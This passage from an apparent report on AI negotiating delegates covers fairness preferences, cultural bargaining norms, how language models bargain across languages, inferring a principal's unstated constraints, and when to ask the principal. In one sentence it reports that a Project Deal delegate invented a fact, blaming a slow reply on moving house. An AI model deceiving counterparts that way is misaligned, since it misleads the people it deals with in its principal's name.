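But the average can't show how many people are above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt's assumed figures average 0.315, almost the same as the later estimate, with 40% of people above 0.5. If everybody had a β of 0.33, the average would also be about the same, but nobody would choose the equal split. Nunnari and Pozzi found large differences between individuals, so it's unlikely that everybody has a similar β. They also found lower values of β in experiments where the other person could respond than in those where people simply chose between outcomes. Negotiation is more like the experiments where the other person could respond.

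Dictator games give a more direct count of equal sharers. In the experiment above, a fifth of people gave half, and in another Fehr and Schmidt cite, about two-fifths did. But these people were dividing money an experimenter had just handed them, and a designer who has to do weeks of work for the fee may feel less generous. Equal sharers are probably a sizeable minority, so a delegate should allow for the possibility that its principal is one without assuming it.

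### The same person with different counterparts

A principal's attitude to being ahead can also vary with the counterpart. In *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) asked people to rank dispute outcomes that gave different amounts to themselves and another person. The disputes were personal or about business, and the relationship with the other person was positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how satisfaction depended on the gap between the two payoffs.

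People's satisfaction fell steeply as they dropped further behind the other side, but only slightly as they moved further ahead. The relationship and the type of dispute strongly affected how people felt about being ahead, but not how they felt about being behind.

In the formula, α stays much the same across counterparts, but β varies. The designer might feel uneasy about taking $1,800 from the client who gave them their first job, but not from a client who always pays late. A delegate that had learned the designer's habits from sales to strangers could therefore predict which low offers the designer would refuse, but not how much they would want to leave for a particular client.

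Loewenstein and colleagues found that the further ahead people already were, the less an additional dollar of advantage bothered them. People with this preference should either share equally or take nearly everything, yet most people in the first dictator game did neither.

People may insist more on equal shares with outsiders than with those they feel close to. In *The Price of Equality* (Garcia and Bazerman, 2010), people chose between an equal division and an unequal one that brought more profit. They preferred the profit when dealing with someone from their own social category, but gave it up for equality when dealing with someone from another category, even when both sides would have gained from the unequal division.

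### Deciding through an agent

How fairly people behave may also depend on whether they instruct an agent or decide on the spot. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this.

In the first, 197 people recruited online each had 20 tickets for a $30 lottery and decided how many to offer someone else. Each person played an ultimatum game and an *impunity game*, in which only the person who refuses an offer loses tickets. Those who programmed an agent to make their offers averaged 7.22 tickets, compared with 6.39 for those who made offers directly. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time. Scaled to the designer's $2,000 range, the gap would be about $83.

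In the second experiment, 198 people received offers of only two or three tickets out of 20. People deciding directly accepted 62% of these offers, but those who had programmed an agent in advance accepted only 39%. In the fourth experiment, people facing a stubborn counterpart were less likely to give in or reach a deal when they negotiated through an agent. Programming an agent thus made people more generous, but also less willing to accept unfair treatment.

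In the third experiment, people who committed to their decisions in advance, without any agent, showed the same increased concern for fairness, which suggests that deciding in advance causes the effect. De Melo and colleagues think planning for every possible offer makes people look for a consistent rule, and fairness provides one.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch's *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016) reports offers of 7.09 tickets through an agent and 6.33 directly. Its design and sample are so similar to those of the first 2018 experiment that it adds little independent support. But it also sorted its 194 participants by a questionnaire about how much they valued other people's gains. Cooperative people offered 8.01 tickets and the rest offered 5.41. That difference is more than three times as large as the one between using an agent and deciding directly, so a delegate would learn more by finding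 out what kind of person its principal is.

Other research gives mixed results. De Melo and colleagues cite an earlier negotiation study in which people programmed agents to be more demanding than they were themselves. In contrast, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that, in a game where groups contributed to a common fund to avoid a shared loss, they cooperated more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them. The benefit was smaller when people and agents played together.

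The 2018 agents made no decisions. Their users chose the exact number of tickets, which is very different from typing "get a good price". Köbis and colleagues found much more cheating when people gave a machine a general goal than when they wrote explicit rules for it. The two studies' results are compatible if people behave better when they have to spell out what will happen. A designer who had to set a price for the emergency in advance might well write $9,000, even if they would have accepted a delegate's $12,000 without asking how the delegate reached it.

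Using an agent can also make the other side less generous. In the first 2018 experiment, people offered 7.27 tickets to a human but 6.34 to an agent representing one. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) studied this tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people. Language-model agents overcame it when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. Fairness may therefore benefit the designer somewhat in practice, but that is no reason for a delegate to give away more than a fair share.

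### What a delegate should do unasked

A delegate that settles at $9,000 when it could have got $9,800 has given up $800 of the designer's money for principles the designer may not hold. The designer could have given the client a discount after signing at $9,800, but can't recover money the delegate gave up.

Fehr and Schmidt's figures also support bargaining for the higher price. The table compares a delegate that always splits the $2,000 equally with one that always takes $1,800. It shows the utility, in dollars, that each kind of principal loses compared with the option they would have preferred.

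| β | Share of principals | Loss from an equal split | Loss from taking $1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $800 | $0 |
| 0.25 | 30% | $400 | $0 |
| 0.6 | 40% | $0 | $160 |
| Average | | $360 | $64 |

Selfish principals lose a lot from an unwanted equal split, while principals who would have shared lose much less from getting too much money. Even if those who would have shared had a β of 0.9, the average loss from taking $1,800 would be $256, still below the $360 average loss from an equal split.

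The case against always taking the most is that a delegate can end up doing something its principal would never do. A designer negotiating in person might hear the strain in the client's voice and stop at $9,000. A delegate that goes on to $12,000 acts in the designer's name, though the designer never decided to profit from the illness. A later refund would help only if the designer learned what had happened, and the client might still remember being squeezed. The table also rests on the assumption that enough money can make up for any unfairness, which is false for someone who refuses on principle to exploit an emergency.

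The two arguments apply to different kinds of fairness. When the client has time, honest information and other designers to choose from, the delegate should try for a good price unless it has evidence that the designer wants to share the gains. It should ask the designer before using an emergency or a client's obvious confusion to charge more. If it can't reach the designer, it could quote the normal price plus any real cost of working faster.

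### When the model prefers the middle

A delegate may also settle halfway because the language model it runs on tends to do so. The designer would see the same $9,000 contract whether the delegate had correctly judged the designer's wishes or would have proposed the midpoint for anyone.

A sale in Project Deal shows how this could happen. The delegate of a participant named Rowan announced that it wanted a bicycle and could spend up to $100. Celine's delegate offered an old folding bicycle for about $75. Rowan's delegate suggested they "meet in the middle at $55", although $55 was not the midpoint of any two prices mentioned. Celine's delegate proposed to "split the difference" at $65, and they agreed on that price. Both delegates ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

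Celine's delegate had Rowan's budget figure before it named a price, but it lowered that price by $10 after one counteroffer. The delegate may tend to compromise, it may have bargained carelessly, or Celine may have been happy with $65. Anthropic found no clear effect of aggressive instructions on prices in that market. That could be because the model has a bargaining habit that instructions barely change, or because most items were too cheap to leave much room for bargaining.

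Other recent results are evidence against a general preference for equality among AI agents. In the 2026 haggling study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that knew the other side's limit got less than half of the surplus. In the 2025 MIT competition, agents running on the same model ranged from taking the whole gain to splitting it evenly, depending on their instructions.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by having the same model conduct the same negotiation for two principals, one who wants every dollar and one who wants to share. If the model proposes $9,000 for both, the preference comes from the model.

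A habit of splitting the surplus equally doesn't even guarantee equal shares. Suppose the client falsely claims that the budget is only $8,500. A delegate with this habit that accepts the figure will propose $8,250. The designer gains $250 and the client $1,750. A designer with an α of 0.5 who knew the real budget would have preferred no contract.

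## Cultural differences in what a negotiator is expected to do

Counterparts differ in how they expect to be treated, so a delegate that proposes the midpoint to everyone may not meet all of their expectations. People learn to negotiate from those around them, and one client may find a message refreshingly plain while another finds it rude. The designer may never have noticed these habits or thought to mention them to a delegate.

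### Expectations that vary

Some negotiators won't discuss terms until they trust the other side, while others expect trust to grow out of a deal that goes well. Negotiators also differ in whether they say outright which terms matter most to them or expect the listener to work it out from hints and from the way offers change.

How often negotiators say "no" also varies by culture. In a textbook table that Saylor Academy reproduces, Brazilian negotiators said it about nine times as often as Americans and 17 times as often as Japanese negotiators. "No, the price is $9,500" might therefore sound ordinary to one client and harsh to another.

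A softer refusal can save the other person's *face*. *Dignity, face, and honor cultures* (Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2016) defines face as self-worth that depends on whether others think a person is meeting stable social obligations, unlike *dignity*, which people judge by their own standards. In a dignity culture, fulfilling an obligation ends it, but in a face culture obligations continue. This may affect how people understand informal promises. If the client says "we'll do the next job together", the designer may hear a pleasantry when the client means a commitment, or the reverse.

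Custom also determines which exaggerations listeners learn to discount. Two antique dealers from the same city may both ignore claims that other buyers are interested, but neither can assume that a dealer abroad will do so. Aslani and colleagues measured how competitively people bargained, but their results don't show which bluffs those people would forgive.

### How negotiators from different countries bargain

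*Negotiation behavior when cultures collide* (Adair, Okumura and Brett, 2001) examines transcripts of American and Japanese managers in a negotiation that allowed joint gains, some bargaining with compatriots and others with someone from the other country. The Americans shared information directly and avoided trying to influence the other side in both settings. The Japanese managers shared information indirectly and used influence among themselves, but adapted when they negotiated with Americans.

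Indirect sharing can still be informative. Suppose the designer offers the client a choice of $9,000 with two rounds of revisions or $8,600 with one. A client who picks the cheaper option shows, without being asked, that the second round is worth less than $400 to them. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) presents offers that cover several issues as a route to joint gains for people who don't trust each other much.

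Negotiators from different countries can miss joint gains that compatriots would find. *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation* (Brett and Okumura, 1998) compared 30 simulated negotiations between Americans and Japanese with 47 among Americans and 18 among Japanese. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains, understood each other's priorities less well, and made less use of the information they did have about those priorities. A delegate that only stated more facts might not solve this problem.

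Aslani and colleagues had participants in the United States, China and Qatar negotiate a new business relationship face to face with someone from their own country. The Chinese and Qatari participants were more competitive than the Americans, although theories that stress harmony in East Asia would predict gentle bargaining in China. IÉSEG's *International business negotiation*, based on an interview with two of the researchers, adds that the participants were undergraduates and that the Chinese and Qatari pairs shared less information and created less value. Jingjing Yao, who grew up in China, says in the same piece that people may seek harmony with friends and family but behave more aggressively in new business relationships.

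A designer's regular client may be more like a friend than a new business contact, so these results are weak evidence of how that client would bargain.

Some theorists explain such shifts through *relational self-construal*, the tendency to think of oneself in terms of one's relationships. This tendency is stronger in some people than in others, and a situation can bring it out or suppress it. Two negotiators who both have it may settle early to protect the relationship and leave money unclaimed. If only one has it, the mismatch may make them more distant from each other. The theory treats economic gains and the state of the relationship as separate results, and an evaluator of the designer's delegate would need to do the same.

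Broad cultural labels may also miss what matters most for the deal. In *Culture and negotiation strategy*, Adair, Brett and colleagues describe their earlier study, which measured five values and norms in each of six cultures, including Brazil and Hong Kong. They had found a direct link to joint gains only for norms about sharing information. Knowing whether the client states priorities openly would help a delegate more than knowing whether the client's country ranks as individualist.

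### What nationality reveals about one person

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework, which compares countries by their average answers to surveys about values. About 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. Hofstede had found that country of residence accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in survey responses. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites research in which variability within countries was 9 to 15 times as large as variability between them.

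The 80% means that a delegate guessing a person's values from nationality alone would often be wrong, even when comparing countries that are fairly far apart. For example, one country might average a standard deviation above the mean of all countries on some value, and another a standard deviation below. If people within each country follow a bell curve, the delegate would be wrong about the roughly 31% who fall on the other country's side of the midpoint between the two. With more similar countries, it would do little better than chance.

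*Culture and Negotiation* defends using national boundaries to study the subject, because countries have their own social, political and economic institutions. Where courts enforce contracts poorly, for example, people have good reason to establish trust before signing. But a real difference between national averages can be useful to researchers and still be a poor guide to one client. Taras and colleagues suggest that professions and social classes may have more distinct cultures than countries do, so the designer might have more in common with a designer abroad than with a banker at home.

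People from different countries also share many expectations. Viswat and Kobayashi surveyed 96 students in the United States and 102 in Japan for *Negotiation Styles*, and found some views of negotiation common to both groups and others specific to one.

### Language models bargaining in other languages

A delegate can negotiate differently in different languages even when its instructions mean the same thing. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026), one copy of Gemini 3.6 Flash acted as the seller and another as the buyer in 432 negotiations, half in English and half in Korean. The 12 Craigslist listings and the private price targets were the same in both languages. Some buyers were told to be cooperative or headstrong, and the rest had no instructions about style.

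| Buyer's style | Agreements in English | Agreements in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| No instruction | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All buyers | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Buyers opened at almost the same prices in both languages, but sellers then conceded more in Korean. The extra concession was 35% of the distance between the buyer's and seller's target prices, or about $700 if the targets were $2,000 apart. A designer could lose that much by having the delegate write in the client's language.

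The exact figures depend on the model and the instructions. Many of the English buyers with no assigned style treated their target as a hard limit and walked out. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the test with Qwen3.7 Flash, the gap in agreements fell from 24.8 to 13.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that reached zero. They also translated the instructions, so "headstrong" may have been a weaker command in Korean. A weaker command can't explain the largest gap, which was among buyers with no assigned style. The experiment shows how models behave under translated prompts, and Eom and Khandwekar warn against using it to stereotype people.

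Models can be less agreeable in other languages than in English, though the effect depends on the game. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati with four older models, including GPT-4o. In an ultimatum game, models accepted 93% of proposals in English but 84% in Gujarati and 87% in Punjabi. First offers averaged 38 units out of 100 in Punjabi and 43 in English. In a buying and selling game, however, nearly all negotiations ended in agreement, and the division of the surplus did not differ detectably between languages. An evaluator who tests a delegate only in English therefore can't assume that it will bargain the same way in other languages.

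Assigning a model a nationality can also elicit stereotypes. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to attribute emotions while adopting different nationalities. One model's answer as an Indian treated heated discussions as common because of "cultural and family expectations", while an answer from a Chinese persona referred to harmony and respect for elders. The task involved no bargaining, but a delegate told only that a new client is Chinese might rely on the same cliché about harmony and be unprepared for the competitive bargaining that Aslani and colleagues observed.

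*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) also assigns cultures to models, but its agents seek a compromise on values and do not bargain over a price.

### The norms a model follows when told nothing

When nobody mentions culture, many models give answers closest to American ones. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with Hofstede's cultural scores for several countries. Five were closest to the United States, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 aligned strongly with Iran, and Mistral Large was close to none of the countries. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were furthest from China.

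*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise found that models resembled American survey respondents more than Chinese ones. The difference shrank when researchers asked the questions in Chinese, told the model it was from China, or used a Chinese-made model. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as the two countries' populations. The two findings are compatible, because a Chinese model can answer less like Americans than an American model does and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese respondents. The debate study compared only statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed, which makes the contrast between the groups look larger.

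Models' advice shows a similar pattern. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) posed as users from ten countries and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on personal dilemmas. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. Japan was the exception, because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys suggest. The models were also unusually deferential about challenging a manager, which could matter to someone whose delegate is negotiating a pay rise. Using the local language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more so. Two other language models scored the advice and agreed only moderately (0.575, where 1 is perfect).

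A model may also recognise a person's background without acting on it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations containing clues such as a local shop or phone number. With one clue, the best models identified the country about 80% of the time, but they often failed to answer in that country's units of measurement. With no clues, most declined to name a country, and those that named one most often chose the United States. Yet they preferred metric units, which Americans mostly don't use, so a model's defaults need not all match the same country.

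Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap for the strongest ones. The same instruction might help a delegate write prices in the right currency, since everyone in a country uses the same one. It is riskier for small talk, because people in the same country differ in whether they want to chat.

### When the designer and the client follow different customs

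Suppose a new manager abroad takes over the contract at the client's firm. The designer is used to discussing terms right away and opening near the final price. In the manager's country, people often chat first and open with offers far apart.

The manager begins by asking about the designer's family. A delegate that replies only with a price may seem cold. If it chats, it must either share facts the designer might prefer to keep private or invent some. A delegate in Project Deal invented one when it blamed a slow reply on moving house. The designer could take the first call and leave the terms to the delegate.

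The opening price is harder to get right. Suppose the manager will offer $6,500 and expects to settle halfway between the two opening figures. If the delegate opens at $9,500, they will settle at $8,000, which leaves the designer no surplus. If it opens at $11,900, they will settle at $9,200. But a manager who takes opening prices at face value would accept $9,500 and walk away from $11,900, because the firm can pay only $10,000. The table shows the designer's surplus.

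| Delegate's opening price | Manager expects haggling | Manager takes prices at face value |
|---|---|---|
| $9,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| $11,900 | $1,200 | $0 |

Suppose the manager's nationality suggests that they expect haggling, and such guesses are right 69% of the time, as in the example of two distant countries. The high opening then brings an average surplus of $828, compared with $465 for the designer's usual opening. Opening high does better on average, but it loses the contract in the 31% of cases where the guess is wrong.

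The delegate would do better to invite the manager to suggest a budget first, to find out which custom the manager follows. A figure of $6,500 would suggest that the manager expects to haggle, and one near $9,000 would suggest that the manager means the figure literally. If the delegate could always tell which custom applied, the average surplus would rise to $1,293. The real gain would be smaller, because a low figure might also mean that the firm has little money.

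### Four defaults

A delegate that knows little about either side's customs still has to start somewhere.

| Default | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Follow the principal's norms | The counterpart takes ordinary conduct for rudeness or weakness |
| Follow the counterpart's norms | The delegate stereotypes the counterpart, or gives up something the principal values |
| Follow the model's own norms | Neither side chose them, and they may change with the language |
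| Ask first | Questions cost time and can offend, and the person may not know the answer |

A delegate has a strong reason to follow its principal's norms, because it writes in the principal's name. But a designer who prefers short emails rarely wants to insult anyone, and copying that style can damage a relationship the designer values if the recipient finds it rude. A delegate can also stereotype its own principal, for example by assuming that someone with a Japanese name wants it to be indirect.

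Adapting to the counterpart can spread competitive tactics, even though it seems considerate. Ramirez-Marin, Brett and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Adaptation in Intercultural Negotiation*, found that Americans and Spaniards adapted strongly to each other's tactics when they bargained together. The Spaniards did better than their American counterparts, but still gained less than Americans who bargained among themselves. Adaptation should also stay within the principal's side constraints. For example, the designer may refuse to use an invented offer even if such offers are common in the manager's trade.

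Leaving the matter to the model is risky, although it requires no information about anyone. Eom and Khandwekar found that the same seller can become much more generous when the conversation moves into Korean, and the developer would have no reason to suspect that the language had affected the price.

Asking the designer what the new manager expects avoids some guesses, but the designer may know nothing about the manager and answer with a stereotype. Asking the manager a question such as "Would you like to chat before we discuss money?" is itself very direct, and it is often more tactful to notice how the manager writes and reply in a similar style.

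A sensible delegate would combine these approaches by keeping the designer's limits and principles fixed and adjusting its manner to what this manager does. It could ask a question because of the manager's nationality, but shouldn't assume the answer on that basis. The delegate should ask when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. For example, if the manager writes "we'll do the next job together" and then wants $500 off, the delegate should ask whether the firm is committing to that job before treating the promise as a reason to lower the price.

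## Inferring constraints the principal has not stated

The delegate may know as little about the designer as it does about the new manager. Its only instruction is to "get a good price", so it must work out what the designer would object to. It can start from what most people want, look at the designer's past deals, consider the state of the relationship with the client, or ask the designer.

### What most people would want

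Suppose 60% of designers would refuse on principle to invent a rival offer. A delegate that knows nothing else about this designer should start with a probability of 0.6 that the designer has the constraint "tells no lies". Statisticians call this starting estimate a *prior*, and the delegate should revise it as it learns more.

Common norms are a good guide to what a principal wants only when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose half of all designers would give up $600 to keep an old client happy, and the other half would give up nothing. A delegate that always conceded the average, $300, would be wrong for every designer. A delegate may also apply the wrong country's norms, since many models lean towards American values when nobody mentions culture.

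Models sometimes follow a norm even when it conflicts with a goal they know about. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) ran 720 games in which two language models shared materials that each needed for private projects that earned points. A model working alone with full information could find the best joint plan, but pairs often missed it. One of the four causes was that the models tended to split materials equally when another division would have earned more. If there are six planks and each project takes four, an equal split gives each model three planks, and neither can finish a project.

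Those models had exact values for their projects. A delegate told only to "get a good price" has less information to counter the same habit.

### What past deals reveal

If the designer could have gained by lying and never did, that is evidence of a constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a known goal, such as reaching a destination by a short route, and gives each possible route a probability that rises with its reward. Forbidding some routes makes the remaining ones more likely, so the algorithm looks for the constraint that forbids the routes with the highest total probability without forbidding any the person took. It adds constraints one at a time and stops when another would barely improve the fit.

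Suppose a designer who cared only about price would lie in 30% of the deals where lying would get a better price, and would email a client on a Sunday in only 1% of them. A rule against lying makes each honest deal 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as likely. A rule against Sunday emails makes each deal without one just 1.01 times as likely. After five such deals with no lies and no Sunday emails, the rule against lying makes the record about six times as likely, while the rule against Sunday emails makes almost no difference.

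Scobee and Sastry treat every candidate constraint as equally likely at the start and assume that nobody breaks a constraint they have. A delegate can drop both assumptions by using Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with new evidence:

P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) / [P(D | C) × P(C) + P(D | not C) × P(not C)]

Here C is the constraint "tells no lies" and D is the record of past deals. The prior, P(C), is 0.6. In five past deals a lie would have paid, and the designer told none. The chance of no lie in any one deal is 0.98 if the designer has the constraint, which allows for an occasional lapse, and 0.7 if not. The revised probability, called the *posterior*, is

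(0.6 × 0.98⁵) / (0.6 × 0.98⁵ + 0.4 × 0.7⁵) = 0.542 / (0.542 + 0.067) ≈ 0.89

The designer's good record raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.89. But people sometimes fall short of their own standards, and the posterior depends on how often the delegate expects this. The table shows the posterior for different lapse rates among people who have the constraint.

| Deals in which they lie anyway | Posterior after five honest deals | Posterior after four honest deals and one lie |
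|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.63 |

If the delegate assumes that people never lapse, as Scobee and Sastry's method does, it must conclude from a single lie that the designer has no constraint against lying. Yet the designer may have told that lie in a bad month and later regretted it. If the delegate assumes that lapses are common, one lie hardly counts against the constraint, but five honest deals are also weaker evidence for it. The delegate can't tell which assumption is right from past conduct alone, because it can't see how the designer felt afterwards.

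The delegate also has to know that lying would have benefited the designer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Scobee and Sastry assume the observer already knows the rewards. Suppose the five clients checked every claim, so even a designer without scruples would have been honest 95% of the time. The posterior would then be only 0.64. Similarly, in Scobee and Sastry's simulation on a grid of 81 squares, the method failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would have made that move even without the ban.

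A short record can also suggest constraints that don't exist. In the simulation, the proportion of false constraints rose as the number of recorded journeys fell. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the method found the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that weren't there. A freelance designer may have only a handful of past contracts. If the designer has never asked for a deposit, a delegate might conclude that the designer objects to deposits, when the idea has never come up. Scobee and Sastry suggest considering only constraints from a list of plausible ones. For a negotiation, that list could include bans on lying and exploiting emergencies but leave out incidental habits.

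### What the state of the relationship reveals

A delegate with no record of past deals may still be able to see the current state of the relationship between the designer and the client. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a place where people have been living or working already reflects what they want. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot can infer that she has taken care not to break it.

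The algorithm considers many things that Alice might want. For each, it simulates how she would have behaved and calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room in its present state. It then chooses the preferences that best explain that state, so the robot never has to watch Alice act.

It can work out tasks as well as things to avoid. In another simulation, the robot found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In both simulations it did better than a robot that followed only the stated goal.

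The designer's client may have come back for six years, paid on time and kept sending friendly emails. Careless bargaining would probably have ended the relationship by now, so its survival suggests that the designer has taken care, and six good years are stronger evidence of this than one. Shah and colleagues likewise found that their algorithm still correctly inferred what to avoid when it overestimated how long Alice had been acting, but it did worse at inferring what she wanted done. If Alice had picked only two apples in a very long time, it concluded that she didn't care much for apples. A delegate could make the same mistake about a designer who has taken the client to lunch only twice in six years.

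Relationships differ from vases in several ways that make the inference weaker:

- **Visibility.** Shah and colleagues gave the robot a list of relevant features and told it how each action would change the room, and they call these assumptions unrealistic. Nobody can give a delegate a complete list of what matters in a friendship, or tell it how the client will react to each message.
- **Who did the work.** A vase can't help to keep itself intact, but a client can. The relationship may have lasted because the client is patient with a difficult designer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people can want something they did nothing to bring about, and give the oxygen in the air as an example.
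- **Temptations that never arose.** When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, its survival was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. Similarly, if the client has never had an emergency before, six good years don't reveal whether the designer would exploit one.
- **Wanting a change.** Preferences inferred in this way usually favour leaving things as they are. Suppose the client has paid $8,500 for every job. The delegate might infer that the designer is happy with $8,500, when in fact the designer is using a delegate because they are tired of it.

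Shah and colleagues handled the conflict between the stated goal and the inferred one by taking a weighted sum of the two and adjusting the weight. They also suggest that the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants. For the designer's fee, asking is clearly better than compromising between a wish to keep the client and a wish to earn more.

### When to ask

Asking takes up the designer's time, so the delegate needs to know when it is worthwhile. It should ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the cost of the question:

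p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the guess is wrong, L is the resulting loss and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a lie would bring the designer $600 and the delegate holds back because of the five honest deals. There is a 0.11 chance that the designer has no constraint against lying, so the expected loss from holding back is 0.11 × $600 = $66. If a question costs the designer $15 in time and annoyance, the delegate should ask. In a bicycle sale with only $60 at stake, the expected loss would be $6.60, so the delegate should hold back without asking.

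The $66 covers only one kind of mistake. If the delegate lied without asking, it would have a 0.89 chance of breaking the designer's rule. For a designer who treats honesty as a side constraint, no gain in price makes up for that. The delegate therefore shouldn't take silence as permission, however expensive it is to ask. If it can't reach the designer, it shouldn't lie.

Asking the principal also makes sense only if the answer could change what the delegate does. A delegate whose developer forbids false claims has no reason to ask whether it may invent an offer. It has more reason to ask about choices it is free to make either way, such as whether to charge more for a rush job or give up $600 to please the client.

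Sometimes the designer won't know the answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that assistants should help people form their preferences, since they often haven't yet. In its simulated shopping conversations, GPT-5.2 reached 57.0% accuracy when clarifying questions could bring out everything the user wanted, but only 27.7% when some preferences needed more than a question. A designer asked "How much is this client's goodwill worth to you?" might make up a number. The delegate would probably learn more by describing two results, such as $9,200 with a pleased client and $9,800 with an irritated one, and asking which the designer prefers.

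### Asking beforehand or when temptation arises

A delegate can interview its principal before the negotiation or wait to ask questions until it faces a real choice. In Project Deal, Anthropic interviewed participants only beforehand, and nobody could ask them anything once trading began.

Interview questions are cheaper than questions during the negotiation, because the designer answers them all in one sitting. Suppose an interview question costs $3 of the designer's time and a question during the negotiation costs $15, because the designer has to stop work and read the messages so far while the client waits. The designer answers the interview question even if the situation never arises, so asking in advance is cheaper only when the chance of needing the answer is above 3/15, or 20%. A delegate should ask beforehand whether the designer hopes to work with the client again, since that affects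 almost every offer. It can leave the question about a sick colleague until somebody is sick, unless the designer will soon be unreachable, for example on a long flight.

The designer may also answer differently at the two times. When asked in an interview, "Would you ever invent a rival offer?", the designer is likely to state a principle. Later, with $600 within reach, the designer may be tempted to make an exception. De Melo and colleagues found that people were fairer when they committed to decisions in advance. But the later answer is better informed, because the designer now knows how much money is at stake and how the client has behaved.

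If the designer says "never" on Monday and "go on, then" on Thursday, the delegate can't tell whether the designer is giving in to temptation or has realised that the principle was less firm than it sounded. When it asks on Thursday, it should remind the designer of Monday's answer so that they can change their mind deliberately.

### How well language models infer and ask

Recent tests suggest that models are much better at carrying out a task than at working out how a particular person wants it done. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) gave seven models 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, whose invented user had a history of 3,051 events, from restaurant bookings to messages. The models could infer some of the missing details from this history but had to ask the user, played by another language model, for the rest. For example, if the user wanted a table at "my usual restaurant",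 past bookings would show which restaurant but not how many people were coming this time.

Claude Opus 5 did best. It completed 91.6% of the required actions, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. It made the right choice 76.3% of the time when the answer was in the history, and 51.3% of the time when it had to ask.

The main problem was that the models rarely asked, and none asked for even half of the details that only the user could supply. Some mistakes happened because a model didn't notice there was a choice, as when one booked a trip on the dates the app had already filled in. In other cases, the model noticed that a detail was missing but guessed. One of the weaker models, Qwen3.8-27B, often wrote "should I ask?" in its reasoning and then decided not to.

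Ning and colleagues also tried telling two models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting, while still allowing questions later.

| Model and method | Needed details it asked for | Useful share of its requests | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking only as it worked | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also asking beforehand | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
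| Qwen3.8-27B, asking only as it worked | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, also asking beforehand | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

Asking beforehand greatly improved the results but also led to more unnecessary questions. This supports interviewing the principal first, even when the delegate can ask later, because a delegate that waits for the right moment to ask may miss it.

The models asked more than twice as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. But a delegate that could profit from the client's emergency meets no such obstacle, since the client is willing to pay. A developer may therefore need to specify such situations in advance and require the delegate to ask whenever one arises.

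Models can also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had models carry out computer tasks for simulated users with different personalities. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the models' 609 questions, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Some answers were also misleading. When a model asked the four simulated users which year they meant, they all said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the model failed every time.

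A model can also miss constraints that it could have discovered without asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models in 205 simulated situations. For example, a user might ask an assistant to turn on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment, when emergency contacts should still be able to get through. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of situations. That figure understates how well models would handle ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any situation that all their trial models handled correctly. Newer models may also do better.

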